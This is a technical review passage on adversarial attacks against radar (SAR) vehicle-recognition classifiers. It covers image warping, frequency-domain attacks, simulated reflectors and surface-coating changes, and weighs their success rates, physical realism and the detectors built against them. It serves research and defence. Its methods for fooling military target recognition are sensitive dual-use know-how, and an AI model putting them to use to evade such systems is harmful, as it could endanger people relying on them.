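An attacker can also warp an image, shifting parts of it by small distances without adding brightness. A bright corner of a tank stays bright but appears slightly to one side. Pixel norms overstate such changes, because moving one bright point by a pixel can change two pixels by most of the intensity range while the image looks almost the same. Other attacks convert the image into spatial frequencies, alter some of them and convert it back. The phase often mentioned in this work is the phase of a frequency component, not the phase that the radar measured.

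### Warping with a thin-plate spline

Zhang and colleagues published SRAW, short for Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping, in January 2026. The attacker divides the chip into a grid and places a control point at the centre of each cell. The attack chooses an offset for every control point, and a smooth function carries the rest of the image along. For a pixel at (u, v), the new horizontal coordinate is

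g(u, v) = a₁ + a₂u + a₃v + Σ wᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² ln r

where rᵢ is the distance from the pixel to control point i. The terms with a₁, a₂ and a₃ shift, stretch or shear the whole image, and the sum adds local bends. A function of the same form gives the vertical coordinate. The coefficients come from a set of linear equations, which make each control point land exactly on its target. This function is called a thin-plate spline because it has the shape of a thin metal sheet pinned at those points, the surface that bends least. Bicubic interpolation then computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the 16 old pixels around its source position.

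The attack solves

maximise L(F(warp(x, ξ)), y), with ‖ξ_target‖ ≤ r_target and ‖ξ_background‖ ≤ r_background

where ξ is the set of offsets and the limit for the background is the looser one. A 3 by 3 grid, for example, has only 18 offsets, whereas an additive attack on a 128 by 128 chip has 16,384 free values. Every step of the warp is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the offsets. Zhang and colleagues average this gradient over several warped copies, add momentum, take a step, and pull back any offsets that exceed their limit.

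The limits apply to control points, not to pixels. Any part of a vehicle between a target point and a background point moves by an intermediate amount, which can exceed r_target. On a coarse grid, this could affect much of the vehicle.

Separate limits for the vehicle and the background make sense for preserving the label as well as for concealment. Shifting the surrounding grass does not change the vehicle's class. But at MSTAR's resolution, moving one scattering centre by a single resolution cell relative to another displaces part of the vehicle by a foot, and enough such shifts could turn one vehicle's layout into another's.

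### Success rates and imperceptibility

Zhang and colleagues attacked five networks on MSTAR in a white-box setting. They measured image quality only on the attacks against VGG, using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Lower LPIPS scores mean greater similarity.

| Attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.36% | 31.24 dB | 0.457 | 0.380 |
| MI-FGSM | 71.34% | 30.85 dB | 0.437 | 0.405 |
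| PGD | 74.26% | 31.48 dB | 0.511 | 0.344 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.41% | 29.01 dB | 0.563 | 0.352 |
| LoRa-PGD | 71.52% | 28.91 dB | 0.525 | 0.472 |
| DeCoWa | 73.31% | 26.86 dB | 0.472 | 0.383 |
| SRAW | 78.35% | 30.09 dB | 0.572 | 0.293 |

SRAW had the highest success rate on every network, from 71% on DenseNet to 86% on ResNeXt. It also had the best SSIM and LPIPS, though its SSIM lead over Carlini–Wagner was less than 0.01. An SSIM of 0.57 is low in absolute terms, so the warp is still visible, though less so than the other attacks' perturbations.

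The competing attacks look weaker than they should. PGD with full access to a network should do at least as well as a single FGSM step of the same size, but FGSM beat it on VGG and ResNeXt. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, but its PSNR implies that it changed the images more than FGSM did. If pixels run from 0 to 1, PGD's PSNR of 31.48 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.027, and it still failed on a quarter of the chips. Against Brignac and colleagues' undefended classifier, PGD succeeded on every chip with a budget of 0.005, which implies a PSNR of at least 46 dB. The two studies used different networks and preprocessing, but better-tuned baselines might have closed the four-point gap between PGD and SRAW.

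The same comparison casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' reason for warping. They argue that radar images contain too little information for additive attacks to succeed without visible perturbations.

SRAW also transferred well. When Zhang and colleagues created warps using one network and tested them on the others, accuracy fell by 73.33% on average, almost as much as in the white-box tests. That is unusual, since Wan and colleagues' single-surrogate attack succeeded only 36% of the time against unseen networks. Perhaps the warp exploits a weakness that all the networks share, or the networks tolerate hardly any deformation. Testing random warps within the same limits would help distinguish these explanations.

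### How much classifiers rely on the background

Zhang and colleagues allow more movement in the background because they believe that SAR classifiers rely on it too much. Their own evidence is a set of Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the regions whose features contribute most to a class score. In their examples, the maps highlight the grass more than the vehicle. Shaya cites a similar 2018 finding by Heiligers and Huizing, who used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes.

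Heat maps show where a network responds, but not how much each region contributes to the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured these contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They split each chip into target, shadow and clutter, and replaced missing regions with weak random noise. A region's Shapley value is the average gain in the correct class's score when that region is restored, across every order in which the three could be restored. The table gives the shares for four of their eight networks.

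| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% |

Clutter contributed more than the target in four of the eight networks, although all eight classified at least 92% of the test chips correctly. These contributions depend somewhat on the noise that replaces a missing region, because none of the networks was trained on such chips.

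Li and colleagues found that one reason networks rely on clutter is the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness. This ratio differs between classes but is nearly the same in training and test chips, so a network can use it to tell classes apart. When they rescaled the clutter so that each chip had a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB, the clutter's contribution fell. Large networks still relied on the clutter, which Li and colleagues attribute to its texture, because rescaling changes brightness but leaves the pattern of grains intact. A warp does roughly the opposite, because interpolation alters texture but preserves average brightness. If SRAW exploits the background, it probably does so through texture.

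Newer data have not removed the problem. ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of civilian vehicle, recorded in five scenes. With the vehicles blanked out, Shaya's network still identified 63.3% of the test chips, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blanked square could explain only a little of this, because a network given only that position scored 5.2%. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background even more and reached 67.5%.

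A classifier that relies on the background can fail without any attack when the scene changes. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy on the cluttered scenes was 22.8% with whole chips and 30.8% when both the training and test images showed only the vehicle. Background alone gave 75.6% accuracy in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones.

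These studies make a background attack plausible, but SRAW warps both the vehicle and the background, so its success rates do not show which region caused the misclassifications. Setting r_target to zero would not fully isolate the background's effect, because the spline would still bend the vehicle between control points. A better test would apply the same warps to networks trained only on the vehicle.

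### What a warp does to speckle

Zhang and colleagues measured image quality but not speckle statistics. For a rough estimate of how the warp affects speckle, suppose single-look clutter has independent pixels and the warp uses the common cubic kernel, whose weights at a half-pixel shift are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. The weights add up to one, so the mean stays the same. Interpolating in each direction multiplies the variance by the sum of the squared weights, 0.64. The table shows the result for equal horizontal and vertical shifts.

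| Shift in each direction | Remaining spread of amplitude | Equivalent looks | Correlation of adjacent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pixels | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Quarter pixel | 81% | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Half pixel | 64% | 2.3 | 0.38 |

The warp roughly preserves local brightness but blurs the speckle wherever source positions fall between pixels. In a smooth warp, the fractional part of the shift changes gradually across the image. If the displacement grows by three pixels over 60 pixels, bands of blurred speckle recur every 20 pixels, with sharp speckle between them. A defender could look for these bands by measuring the number of looks in small patches. Stretching also enlarges the speckle grains, whereas genuine speckle has about the same grain size throughout a chip because the radar's resolution determines it.

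Real pixels are already correlated, so the smoothing would be weaker than in the table. Smoothing does not prove an attack, because ordinary processing can also cause it. ATRNet-STAR, for instance, provides each image in both slant range (distance from the radar) and ground range, and converting one to the other normally requires interpolation. However, that conversion follows the viewing geometry, while an adversarial warp distorts different parts of the chip differently.

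Cubic interpolation can also produce negative amplitudes, which are physically impossible. If an isolated pixel has an amplitude of 0.8 and the surrounding clutter is 0.03, a half-pixel shift along one axis gives a nearby pixel an amplitude of −0.018. Software would have to clip this to zero, leaving a black dot beside the bright point. This should be rarer in MSTAR, where the radar's filter spreads bright points over several pixels.

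Interpolating amplitudes also ignores interference. Halfway between two complex pixels with equal amplitudes and opposite phases, averaging the complex values gives zero, while averaging the amplitudes gives the full amplitude. Warping an amplitude image therefore generally gives a different result from warping the complex image and then taking its amplitude. Zhang and colleagues leave physical feasibility to future work, which they plan to base on how the radar signal is formed and processed.

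Smoothing might explain some of SRAW's success if the classifiers rely on the texture of the grass. Repeating the final warp with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies pixel values without averaging them, would separate the effect of moving the speckle grains from the effect of blurring them.

### The flow-field attack

A flow field gives each pixel its own horizontal and vertical offset, so it needs a smoothness penalty to keep neighbouring pixels together. stAdv, a 2018 attack on photographs, finds such a field by optimisation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea in *Generating Adversarial Examples on SAR Images by Optimizing Flow Field Directly in Frequency Domain* (2022).

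Later papers disagree about what this attack changes. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, write that it operates on complex SAR images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain*, write that it applies a discrete cosine transform to the SAR image and optimises the flow field there. For a row of N pixels xₙ, the cosine transform computes

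Xₖ = Σ xₙ cos(πk(n + ½)/N)

Each coefficient measures how strongly a wave of one frequency is present. The coefficients of a real image are real numbers.

The account by Liu and colleagues is more likely to be right because it names a specific operation. Cui and colleagues instead sort attacks into those on "temporal domain grayscale images" and "frequency domain complex images". These labels confuse whether the data include radar phase with whether they are arranged by position or by frequency. A single-look complex image has one complex number for each position, so it is not in the frequency domain. Cui and colleagues also put a low-frequency attack by Peng and colleagues (2023) in the complex group, but Lemeire and colleagues describe that attack as smoothing with a Gaussian kernel and changing a network's internal features, neither of which requires complex data. The two accounts could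 both be true if the attack transformed the real and imaginary parts separately, but neither mentions such a step.

If the flow field moves cosine coefficients, as the title suggests, it changes wave patterns that span the whole image rather than warping the scene. Moving part of a coefficient's value to a neighbouring frequency changes the spacing of such a pattern. By contrast, *STBA* (2024), an attack on photographs, separates out the high-frequency part of an image and applies a flow field to it. Cui and colleagues say frequency-domain attacks are more effective and transfer better than attacks on greyscale images, but give no figures for this.

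### Replacing one Fourier coefficient

Liu and colleagues also present their own attack, which takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the pixel image, replaces a single coefficient with a new complex number a + ib, and transforms back. The attacker chooses only four numbers: the coefficient's two coordinates, a, and b. The search needs only the confidence that the victim network assigns to the correct class, so it requires no gradients.

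The replacement adds a stripe pattern to the whole image. If c is the difference between the new coefficient and the old one, the change to a pixel at (x, y) in an M by N image is

|c| cos(2π(u₀x/M + v₀y/N) + θ)

where (u₀, v₀) is the chosen frequency and θ is the phase of c. This assumes that the software keeps only the real part of the result. A real image has matching pairs of Fourier coefficients, and changing one without its partner leaves an imaginary remainder.

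An evolutionary algorithm searches for the best trade-off between low confidence in the correct class and high similarity to the original. To measure similarity, Liu and colleagues split both images into layers of increasingly coarse detail and average the SSIM over the layers. The algorithm produces a set of candidates, none of which beats another on both goals. For one 2S1 artillery vehicle, VGG16's confidence in the correct class fell from 100% to 8.39% in the stealthiest of three candidates and to 0.007% in the most aggressive, which still had a similarity of 99.86%.

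The search limits a and b only by the range of values in the image's own spectrum. With the usual scaling, the largest value is the average brightness of the chip, so only the similarity goal keeps the stripes from being about that strong.

Liu and colleagues tested one image from each of four MSTAR classes against five networks. VGG16 and A-ConvNet misclassified all four images, and three YOLO networks misclassified two or three each, for 16 errors in 20 attempts. The abstract's figures for the T62 tank, such as 90.39% for VGG16, are each network's confidence in a single wrong answer, not success rates. Four images are too few to estimate a fooling rate.

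In the comparison on VGG16 and A-ConvNet, the single-coefficient attack succeeded in all eight cases. The basic iterative method, a white-box attack, also succeeded in all eight, usually with higher confidence in the wrong class. Two black-box attacks did worse: Square Attack succeeded in six cases and SimBA in five. Liu and colleagues write that every method except the single-coefficient attack failed on at least one A-ConvNet image, but their table shows the basic iterative method and Square Attack succeeding on all four.

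The similarity scores are weak evidence of concealment. In the same comparison, FGSM with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, scored between 98.75% and 99.54%, slightly higher on average than the single-coefficient attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FGSM had an SSIM of 0.457. The gap is presumably due to differences in scaling, budget and the layered calculation, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank attacks.

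A stripe pattern that is faint in an image can stand out in the image's spectrum. In clutter with a mean amplitude of 0.03, a stripe of amplitude 0.005 is well below the speckle at any one pixel, but over 128 by 128 independent pixels its Fourier coefficient is about 20 times the typical value from speckle. The contrast would be lower in a real chip because a vehicle adds energy at many frequencies. Wang, Zhang and Chen, in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, use frequency content as the first stage of a detector. Images that pass go to two networks, one with adversarial training and one without. The detector caught at least 95.73% of adversarial images.

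### Fourier phase and radar phase

Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on SAR need more physical meaning because SAR images contain both amplitude and phase. But their attack starts from ordinary pixel values and changes Fourier phases, which any photograph has. *PhaseAT* (2026) changes the Fourier phases, but not the magnitudes, of the brightness channel in medical images to train more robust networks.

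The phase of a Fourier component sets where the crests of its wave pattern lie across the image. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that changing magnitudes alters the strength of the frequency components, while changing phases alters their spatial alignment. Radar phase, by contrast, is a property of each pixel, and keeping only the amplitude discards it.

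Changing the phase of a Fourier coefficient can change pixel brightness. For example, if an image has two pixels with amplitudes 3 and 1, its unscaled Fourier coefficients are their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. An attack that shifts the phase of the second coefficient by half a cycle changes it to −2. Transforming back gives pixels of 1 and 3, so the two brightness values have been swapped.

If the radar phase of the second pixel is shifted by half a cycle instead, the complex pixels change from 3 and 1 to 3 and −1, but their amplitudes are still 3 and 1. The Fourier transform of the amplitude image therefore keeps the same magnitude and phase. The transform of the complex image changes from 4 and 2 to 2 and 4, which is why the radar's frequency band can be used to test complex data.

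Two complex images of any size with equal amplitudes but completely different radar phases have identical amplitude images, so the Fourier phases and cosine coefficients of those images are also identical. No computation on the amplitudes alone can recover a particular recording's radar phases. A cosine coefficient of a real image has a sign but no phase. An attacker needs the complex data to change radar phase, and the change matters only if the victim's software uses that data.

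## Attacks built from simulated radar reflections

Scatterer attacks add to a radar image only what a few extra scattering centres would return to the radar, so the change corresponds to a possible object on the ground, unlike a warp or a stripe pattern. The attacker searches over the properties of these scattering centres rather than over pixel values. The label stays correct almost by definition, because a T72 with a reflector attached is still a T72. The attack is useful only if the radar would really have recorded the altered image, so its value depends on how accurately the simulation converts a reflector into pixels.

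Peng and colleagues trace the approach to a 2021 attack by Dang and colleagues, which fooled a two-class classifier 42% of the time. Peng and colleagues extended the approach to ten vehicle classes and eight neural networks in their Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA).

### Seven parameters for one reflection

X-band wavelengths are much shorter than a vehicle, so the total echo is roughly the sum of the echoes from separate structures such as edges and corners. The attributed scattering centre model describes the echo of one such structure. It depends on the radar frequency f and on the viewing angle φ, which changes slightly during the pass:

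E(f, φ) = A · (i f/f_c)^α · exp(−i(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

Here f_c is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light, and sinc(u) = sin(u)/u. The other seven symbols are the scattering centre's parameters. The table gives the limits Peng and colleagues set for them, with γ and φ̄ in rescaled units.

| Parameter | Meaning | Limits |
|---|---|---|
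| A | Strength of the echo | 0 to 10 |
| x | Position in range | 0 to 87 pixels |
| y | Position across range | 0 to 87 pixels |
| α | Change of strength with frequency | −1 to 1 |
| γ | Change of strength with angle, for point-like scatterers | 0 to 2 |
| L | Length | 0 to 5 pixels |
| φ̄ | Orientation, for long scatterers | −1 to 1 |

A point-like scatterer has no length or orientation, and a long one has no γ, so no single scatterer uses all seven.

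Two of the parameters, α and γ, hardly affect the brightness of the image. The MSTAR radar's frequencies span only 6% of f_c, so one unit of α changes the amplitude by about 3% at the edges of the band. The pass covers about 3° of viewing angle, over which γ can change the echo by about 5%. When Peng and colleagues altered the parameters of finished scatterers, the fooling rate changed with strength, position, length and orientation, but not with α or γ.

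### The imaging step

To turn the formula into an image, Peng and colleagues compute the echo at 85 frequencies and 85 angles and resample the values onto a rectangular grid. They then multiply by a window that tapers towards the edges, pad the grid with zeros to 128 by 128, and apply an inverse Fourier transform.

A point scatterer appears in the image as a few bright pixels surrounded by fainter ripples called sidelobes, which arise because the radar covers only a limited range of frequencies and angles. Without a window, the strongest sidelobe has about 22% of the peak amplitude. The window that Peng and colleagues chose keeps sidelobes 35 dB below the peak, or under 2% of its amplitude. For a scatterer of amplitude 1, the sidelobes can still reach 0.018, which is not negligible beside clutter with a mean amplitude of 0.03.

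The fixed pattern of each scatterer's response is the main constraint on the attack. On average, 99% of a scatterer's energy lay in about 50 of a chip's 7,744 pixels. The complex response also stays within the radar's frequency band, because the simulation samples only frequencies within that band.

### Searching within the limits

The attack maximises the classifier's loss over the parameters of one, two or three scatterers. Every imaging step is differentiable, so the attack can use gradients, but the loss has many local peaks and a search from one starting point often fails. Peng and colleagues therefore start 100 candidates at random positions on the vehicle or its shadow. Each candidate takes up to 90 steps of random size in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a step does not raise the loss, the search still accepts it half the time, which helps it escape poor solutions. The search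 keeps the best candidate and can stop early once the network's confidence in the correct class falls below 10%.

The fooling rates below are therefore the best of 100 attempts by an attacker who has the exact image and full access to the network. Someone with a real reflector would get one attempt, before the radar recorded the image.

A scatterer's peak also may not exceed the brightest pixel of the original chip, and the software clips any pixel that rises above 1 after the scatterer is added. In an ablation on 100 chips, Peng and colleagues let a scatterer exceed the brightest pixel by up to 1.5 dB and rescaled each chip to its new maximum, which raised the fooling rate with one scatterer from 45.6% to 79.3%. Rescaling darkens every other pixel, so part of that increase comes from the preprocessing rather than the reflector.

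### Fooling rates with one, two and three scatterers

On the 1,000 chips that all eight networks had classified correctly, one scatterer fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, with rates from 39.5% for MobileNetV2 to 67.3% for AlexNet. Two scatterers raised the average to 77.1%, and three to 87.2%. Sets of three scatterers prepared on one network transferred less well, fooling another network 25.7% of the time on average.

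Adding a few scatterers is not a small perturbation by the usual norms. A single scatterer had an average L2 norm of 2.87, about the same as shifting every pixel of the chip by 8/255. In a separate ablation, scatterers long enough to cover several pixels fooled the networks 57.5% of the time, compared with about 22% for point-like ones. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pixels altered.

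Networks that resisted pixel attacks did not necessarily resist scatterers. PGD, with a budget of about 0.003 per pixel, fooled MobileNetV2 every time and A-ConvNet 2.3% of the time. A single scatterer fooled MobileNetV2 39.5% of the time and A-ConvNet 60.4%. Adversarial training showed the same split between resistance to pixel attacks and resistance to scatterers when Peng and colleagues trained A-ConvNet on a version of the scatterer attack that needs less computation and, separately, on PGD with a budget of 4/255.

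| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on PGD attacks gave almost no protection against scatterer attacks, and training on scatterer attacks made the network more vulnerable to PGD. This directly supports the objection that a network's accuracy on perturbations inside a norm ball is a poor guide to its accuracy on those outside it.

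### Noise and filters

An attack that must work after radar processing should also work after slight noise or smoothing. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding random noise (standard deviation 0.01) or applying a Gaussian or median filter before classification. The table gives average fooling rates across the eight networks.

| Attack | No interference | Noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
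|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scatterer | 53.7% | 53.7% | 43.0% | 40.1% |
| PGD, L∞ budget | 42.4% | 30.2% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| PGD, L0 budget | 65.6% | 64.9% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Smoothed local attack, L2 budget | 80.0% | 79.5% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The scatterer kept at least three quarters of its effect under every kind of interference, while filtering nearly eliminated the effects of PGD and DeepFool. However, the attacks had unequal budgets. Peng and colleagues tried to match them by setting the L∞ budget to the average change per pixel that a scatterer causes, about 0.003, but a scatterer may change a single pixel by hundreds of times as much. DeepFool makes only minimal changes, which almost any interference can undo.

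The attack in the last row is the fairest comparison because its L2 budget equals the scatterer's. It is a version of the speckle-variant attack that smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel and confines the change to a masked region. It contains no model of scattering, yet it beat the scatterer before and after filtering. With a larger budget, matched to three scatterers, it fooled slightly fewer networks than they did before filtering (85.6% against 87.2%) but more after a median filter (77.0% against 62.7%). Surviving a filter therefore seems to require a strong, smooth perturbation, such as a scatterer. The test does not show that the perturbation is physically possible.

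### Amplitudes do not add

The simulation is least convincing where it combines the scatterer with the vehicle. Peng and colleagues add the magnitude of the scatterer's complex image to the amplitude chip. In a footnote, they say this is equivalent to adding the signals, because the Fourier transform is linear.

Linearity guarantees that the complex image of two echoes together is the sum of their separate complex images, but this guarantee does not extend to amplitude images. If z is the original complex pixel and w is the scatterer's response, the radar's amplitude image contains |z + w|, but the attack uses |z| + |w|. The two are equal only if z and w have the same phase or one of them is zero.

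Suppose the original pixel has amplitude 0.5 and the scatterer contributes 0.3. The interference formula gives

|z + w| = √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.30 cos Δ)

where Δ is the phase difference.

| Phase difference | Resulting amplitude | Change from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | +4.1 dB |
| 60° | 0.70 | +2.9 dB |
| 90° (quadrature) | 0.58 | +1.3 dB |
| 120° | 0.44 | −1.2 dB |
| 180° | 0.20 | −8.0 dB |

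Adding magnitudes always gives 0.80, the largest value possible. If all phase differences are equally likely, the average amplitude is about 0.55, so the average rise is 0.05 rather than 0.30, and the pixel gets darker in 40% of cases. SMGAA cannot darken any pixel, because a magnitude is never negative. The simulation sums the scatterers' echoes as complex numbers before taking the magnitude, so scatterers can interfere with one another but not with the vehicle.

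The error from adding amplitudes directly depends on what lies under the scatterer. On clutter of amplitude 0.03, a contribution of 0.3 gives a total amplitude between 0.27 and 0.33, so the assumed 0.33 is not far off. Even here, the speckle varies too little, because adding a constant to Rayleigh clutter leaves its standard deviation at 0.46√R, whereas coherent addition of a strong return raises it to about 0.71√R. The approximation is worst on the bright parts of the vehicle, where the two amplitudes are similar, and good in the shadow, where a real reflector would hardly show up.

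The phase difference is also very hard to control. Moving a scatterer a quarter of a wavelength in range, about 8 millimetres, reverses its phase. For two scatterers 20 centimetres apart across the line of sight, a change of about 2° in viewing angle switches their echoes from reinforcing to cancelling each other. An attacker on the ground should therefore treat the phase difference as random.

Peng and colleagues infer from the finding that α has no effect that an attacker need not match a particular frequency response, but their test could not have detected any effect that works through phase. The factor i^α rotates the phase of the echo by 90° for each unit of α, so going from −1 to 1 reverses the echo's sign. For a single scatterer, taking the magnitude removes that rotation before the scatterer is combined with the vehicle's image.

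This calculation does not determine how much the fooling rates would change. Coherent addition would weaken most scatterers on the vehicle, but it could also create dark gaps in the target's outline, which might fool a classifier just as well. The MSTAR files include phase, so one could measure the change by adding the complex images with many random phase offsets, taking the amplitude of each sum, and reporting the average fooling rate.

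### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

The On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), from *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, uses the same scattering model but requires every scatterer to lie on the vehicle, which excludes its shadow. A scatterer attached to the vehicle can travel with it.

To keep the search differentiable, the attack adds a positioning score to the loss. The score is a sum of narrow Gaussian bumps, one centred on each target pixel, capped so that all positions on the vehicle count equally:

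S(x, y) = min( Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²), 0.5 )

where dⱼ is the distance from the scatterer to target pixel j. On the vehicle the score is flat and the search follows the classifier's loss alone. Outside it, the slope of the score should pull the scatterer back. With the published width of σ = 0.4 pixels, however, the contribution of a single target pixel falls to 0.04 at a distance of one pixel and to about 0.000004 at two. A scatterer that jumps two pixels off the vehicle feels almost no pull.

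In tests on 100 chips and nine classifiers, OTSA did considerably better than SMGAA under the positioning rule, but the comparison favoured OTSA. The evaluation deleted any scatterer outside the vehicle, and SMGAA had not been designed to avoid placing them there.

Ye and colleagues later reported accuracy figures for OTSA that can be roughly compared with Peng and colleagues' results on the same type of network, A-ConvNet.

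| Scatterers | Accuracy under SMGAA | Accuracy under OTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The positioning rule seems to weaken the attack only slightly, although the two studies trained their networks differently and used different test chips. However, OTSA still adds a real-valued scatterer image to a real-valued greyscale chip. Placing all scatterers on the vehicle keeps them out of the shadow, where the radar beam doesn't reach, but makes this addition less accurate.

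Ye and colleagues used OTSA to test a detector built on Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution rather than a fixed number. The detector classifies each image repeatedly with freshly sampled weights and raises an alarm if the results disagree too much. When set to raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary images, it caught between 66% and 86% of attacked ones, and at 20% it caught between 81% and 92%. If one image in 100 were an attack, the 10% setting would raise at least 11 false alarms for every attack it caught. A second step marks the pixels that most influence the classification, and it located between 69% and 94% of the simulated scatterers. This would help an analyst check an alarm if real reflectors look like the simulated ones.

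### Changing the vehicle's surface in a simulator

Another way to avoid adding finished images is to change the object and simulate the radar image again. Cui and colleagues argued for this approach in *Physics-oriented adversarial attacks on SAR image target recognition*, on the grounds that an attack must account for how a physical device changes the imaging equations. Their later attack, SAR-AE-SFP, does this with RaySAR, an open-source simulator that traces rays from the radar to a three-dimensional model and back.

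Cui and colleagues build each vehicle from thousands of small surface patches. RaySAR gives every patch a specular coefficient F_s for mirror-like reflection and a diffuse coefficient F_d for scattering in all directions. It calculates brightness with two formulas from optics:

I_s = F_s (N·H)^(1/F_r)

I_d = F_d I_sig (N·L)^(F_b)

N is the direction the patch faces, L points towards the radar, and H is the direction halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays. I_sig is the strength of the incoming signal, and F_r and F_b describe roughness and surface brightness. The attack leaves the vehicle's shape alone and mixes its coefficients with those of the ground:

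F′ = (1 − m) F_vehicle + m F_ground

As long as the weight m is between 0 and 1, every coefficient stays between the values for the vehicle and the ground, so the attack makes the vehicle look more like its surroundings. It mostly darkens pixels, whereas SMGAA can only brighten them.

RaySAR does not provide gradients, so Cui and colleagues change the weights slightly, run the simulation again and measure the change in the loss. Doing this separately for every patch would take too long, so they divide the patches into 20 batches. If one measurement is used for a whole batch, as their description suggests, the weights of all its patches change together, and the search has far fewer independent choices than there are patches.

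The classifiers' training images were also simulated, at one-degree steps around each vehicle. Before any change to the coefficients, ResNet50's accuracy was 100% for every vehicle. The table gives its accuracy after random changes to the coefficients and after the attack.

| Vehicle | Random changes | SAR-AE-SFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 88.89% | 2.78% |
| BRDM-2 | 100% | 0.00% |
| BTR-60 | 100% | 100% |
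| T72 | 100% | 16.67% |
| ZIL131 | 100% | 13.89% |
| ZSU-23-4 | 100% | 80.56% |

Random changes had almost no effect, so an attacker has to search for ones that work. Success also depends heavily on the vehicle. Cui and colleagues suggest that the BTR-60 differs too much from the other vehicles in outline and texture for a network to confuse it with them. Each percentage is based on 36 views taken ten degrees apart, so the T72 result means that the network recognised the tank in six of them.

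The attack's success also depended on the type of network. On the T72, it succeeded in every view against DenseNet121 but in only 16.67% of views against a vision transformer, which compares image patches with one another instead of sliding small filters across the image.

Cui and colleagues tested other viewing angles by simulating the same optimised T72 surface at 360 azimuths, one degree apart. Averaged over ten networks, the attack succeeded 84.17% of the time at azimuths from 0° to 59°, but only 48.00% from 120° to 179°. They attribute the difference to the position of the simulated camera. A simpler explanation is that different parts of the vehicle face the radar at different azimuths. When they changed one part at a time, a single part of the hull accounted for most of the effect, and that part cannot contribute when it is hidden from the radar.

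Cui and colleagues change the coefficients F_s and F_d but do not link particular values to a coating or its behaviour at X-band. *SAR-PATT* (2024), a later attack from the same university, also relies on RaySAR, which has little material data.

### Does the simulator produce speckle?

Cui and colleagues found that more complex networks were easier to fool. They suggest that such networks overfit the speckle in the background, so a change in contrast between vehicle and ground affects them more. This explanation requires speckle in the images, but the method they describe does not appear to generate any.

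RaySAR, in their account, gives each echo an intensity and a position. For a ray that bounces twice, the range is half the total path length:

r = ½(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

A path length implies a phase of −4πr/λ, but none of the formulas includes it, although Cui and colleagues write of "coherent energy accumulation". Without phase, echoes within a pixel cannot interfere. If the software adds their intensities, amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.3 always combine to 0.58, which gives the correct average intensity but no variation around it. The result is an estimate of the reflectivity R, not a single-look image. Any grain would have to come from ray sampling or separately added noise, and neither necessarily follows the speckle law. Cui and colleagues mention background noise but do not explain where it comes from.

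The networks may have overfitted in another way. The images were one degree apart and split 7:3 between training and testing, so most test images had a near neighbour in the training set. Accuracy reached 100% after 20 passes through the data. A small change in contrast may be enough to make such a network fail, with or without speckle.

SMGAA starts from measured chips with real speckle but combines them with the scatterers incorrectly. SAR-AE-SFP avoids this error by changing the vehicle before imaging, but its images seem to lack the interference that causes speckle. Multiplying those images by artificial speckle in both training and testing would show how much of the attack survives.

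### When the viewing angle is unknown

SMGAA and OTSA optimise the scatterers for one image, which assumes that the attacker knows where the radar will be. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAAIPAA*, which they have since revised and renamed SAIPAS, drop that assumption. They look for one arrangement of reflectors that works from all sides, by maximising the average loss over N views:

maximise over Θ the average of L(F(O(S, vₙ) + O(S̃(Θ), vₙ)), y)

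O is the imaging process, S the original scene, S̃(Θ) the added reflectors with parameters Θ, and vₙ a viewing direction.

The reflector model is more detailed than in the earlier attacks. To find the strength of the return at each viewing angle, it adds up the returns from 15 paths a wave can take between the three plates of a corner reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. The simulation then delays the radar pulse according to the changing distance, demodulates it, and focuses the echoes with a standard SAR algorithm. Lemeire and colleagues note that this type of reflector model agrees well with measurements.

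Each reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth, so four reflectors facing different directions can cover the full circle. An evolutionary algorithm searches over 13 free variables without using gradients. The table gives the average fooling rates on MSTAR in the revised study.

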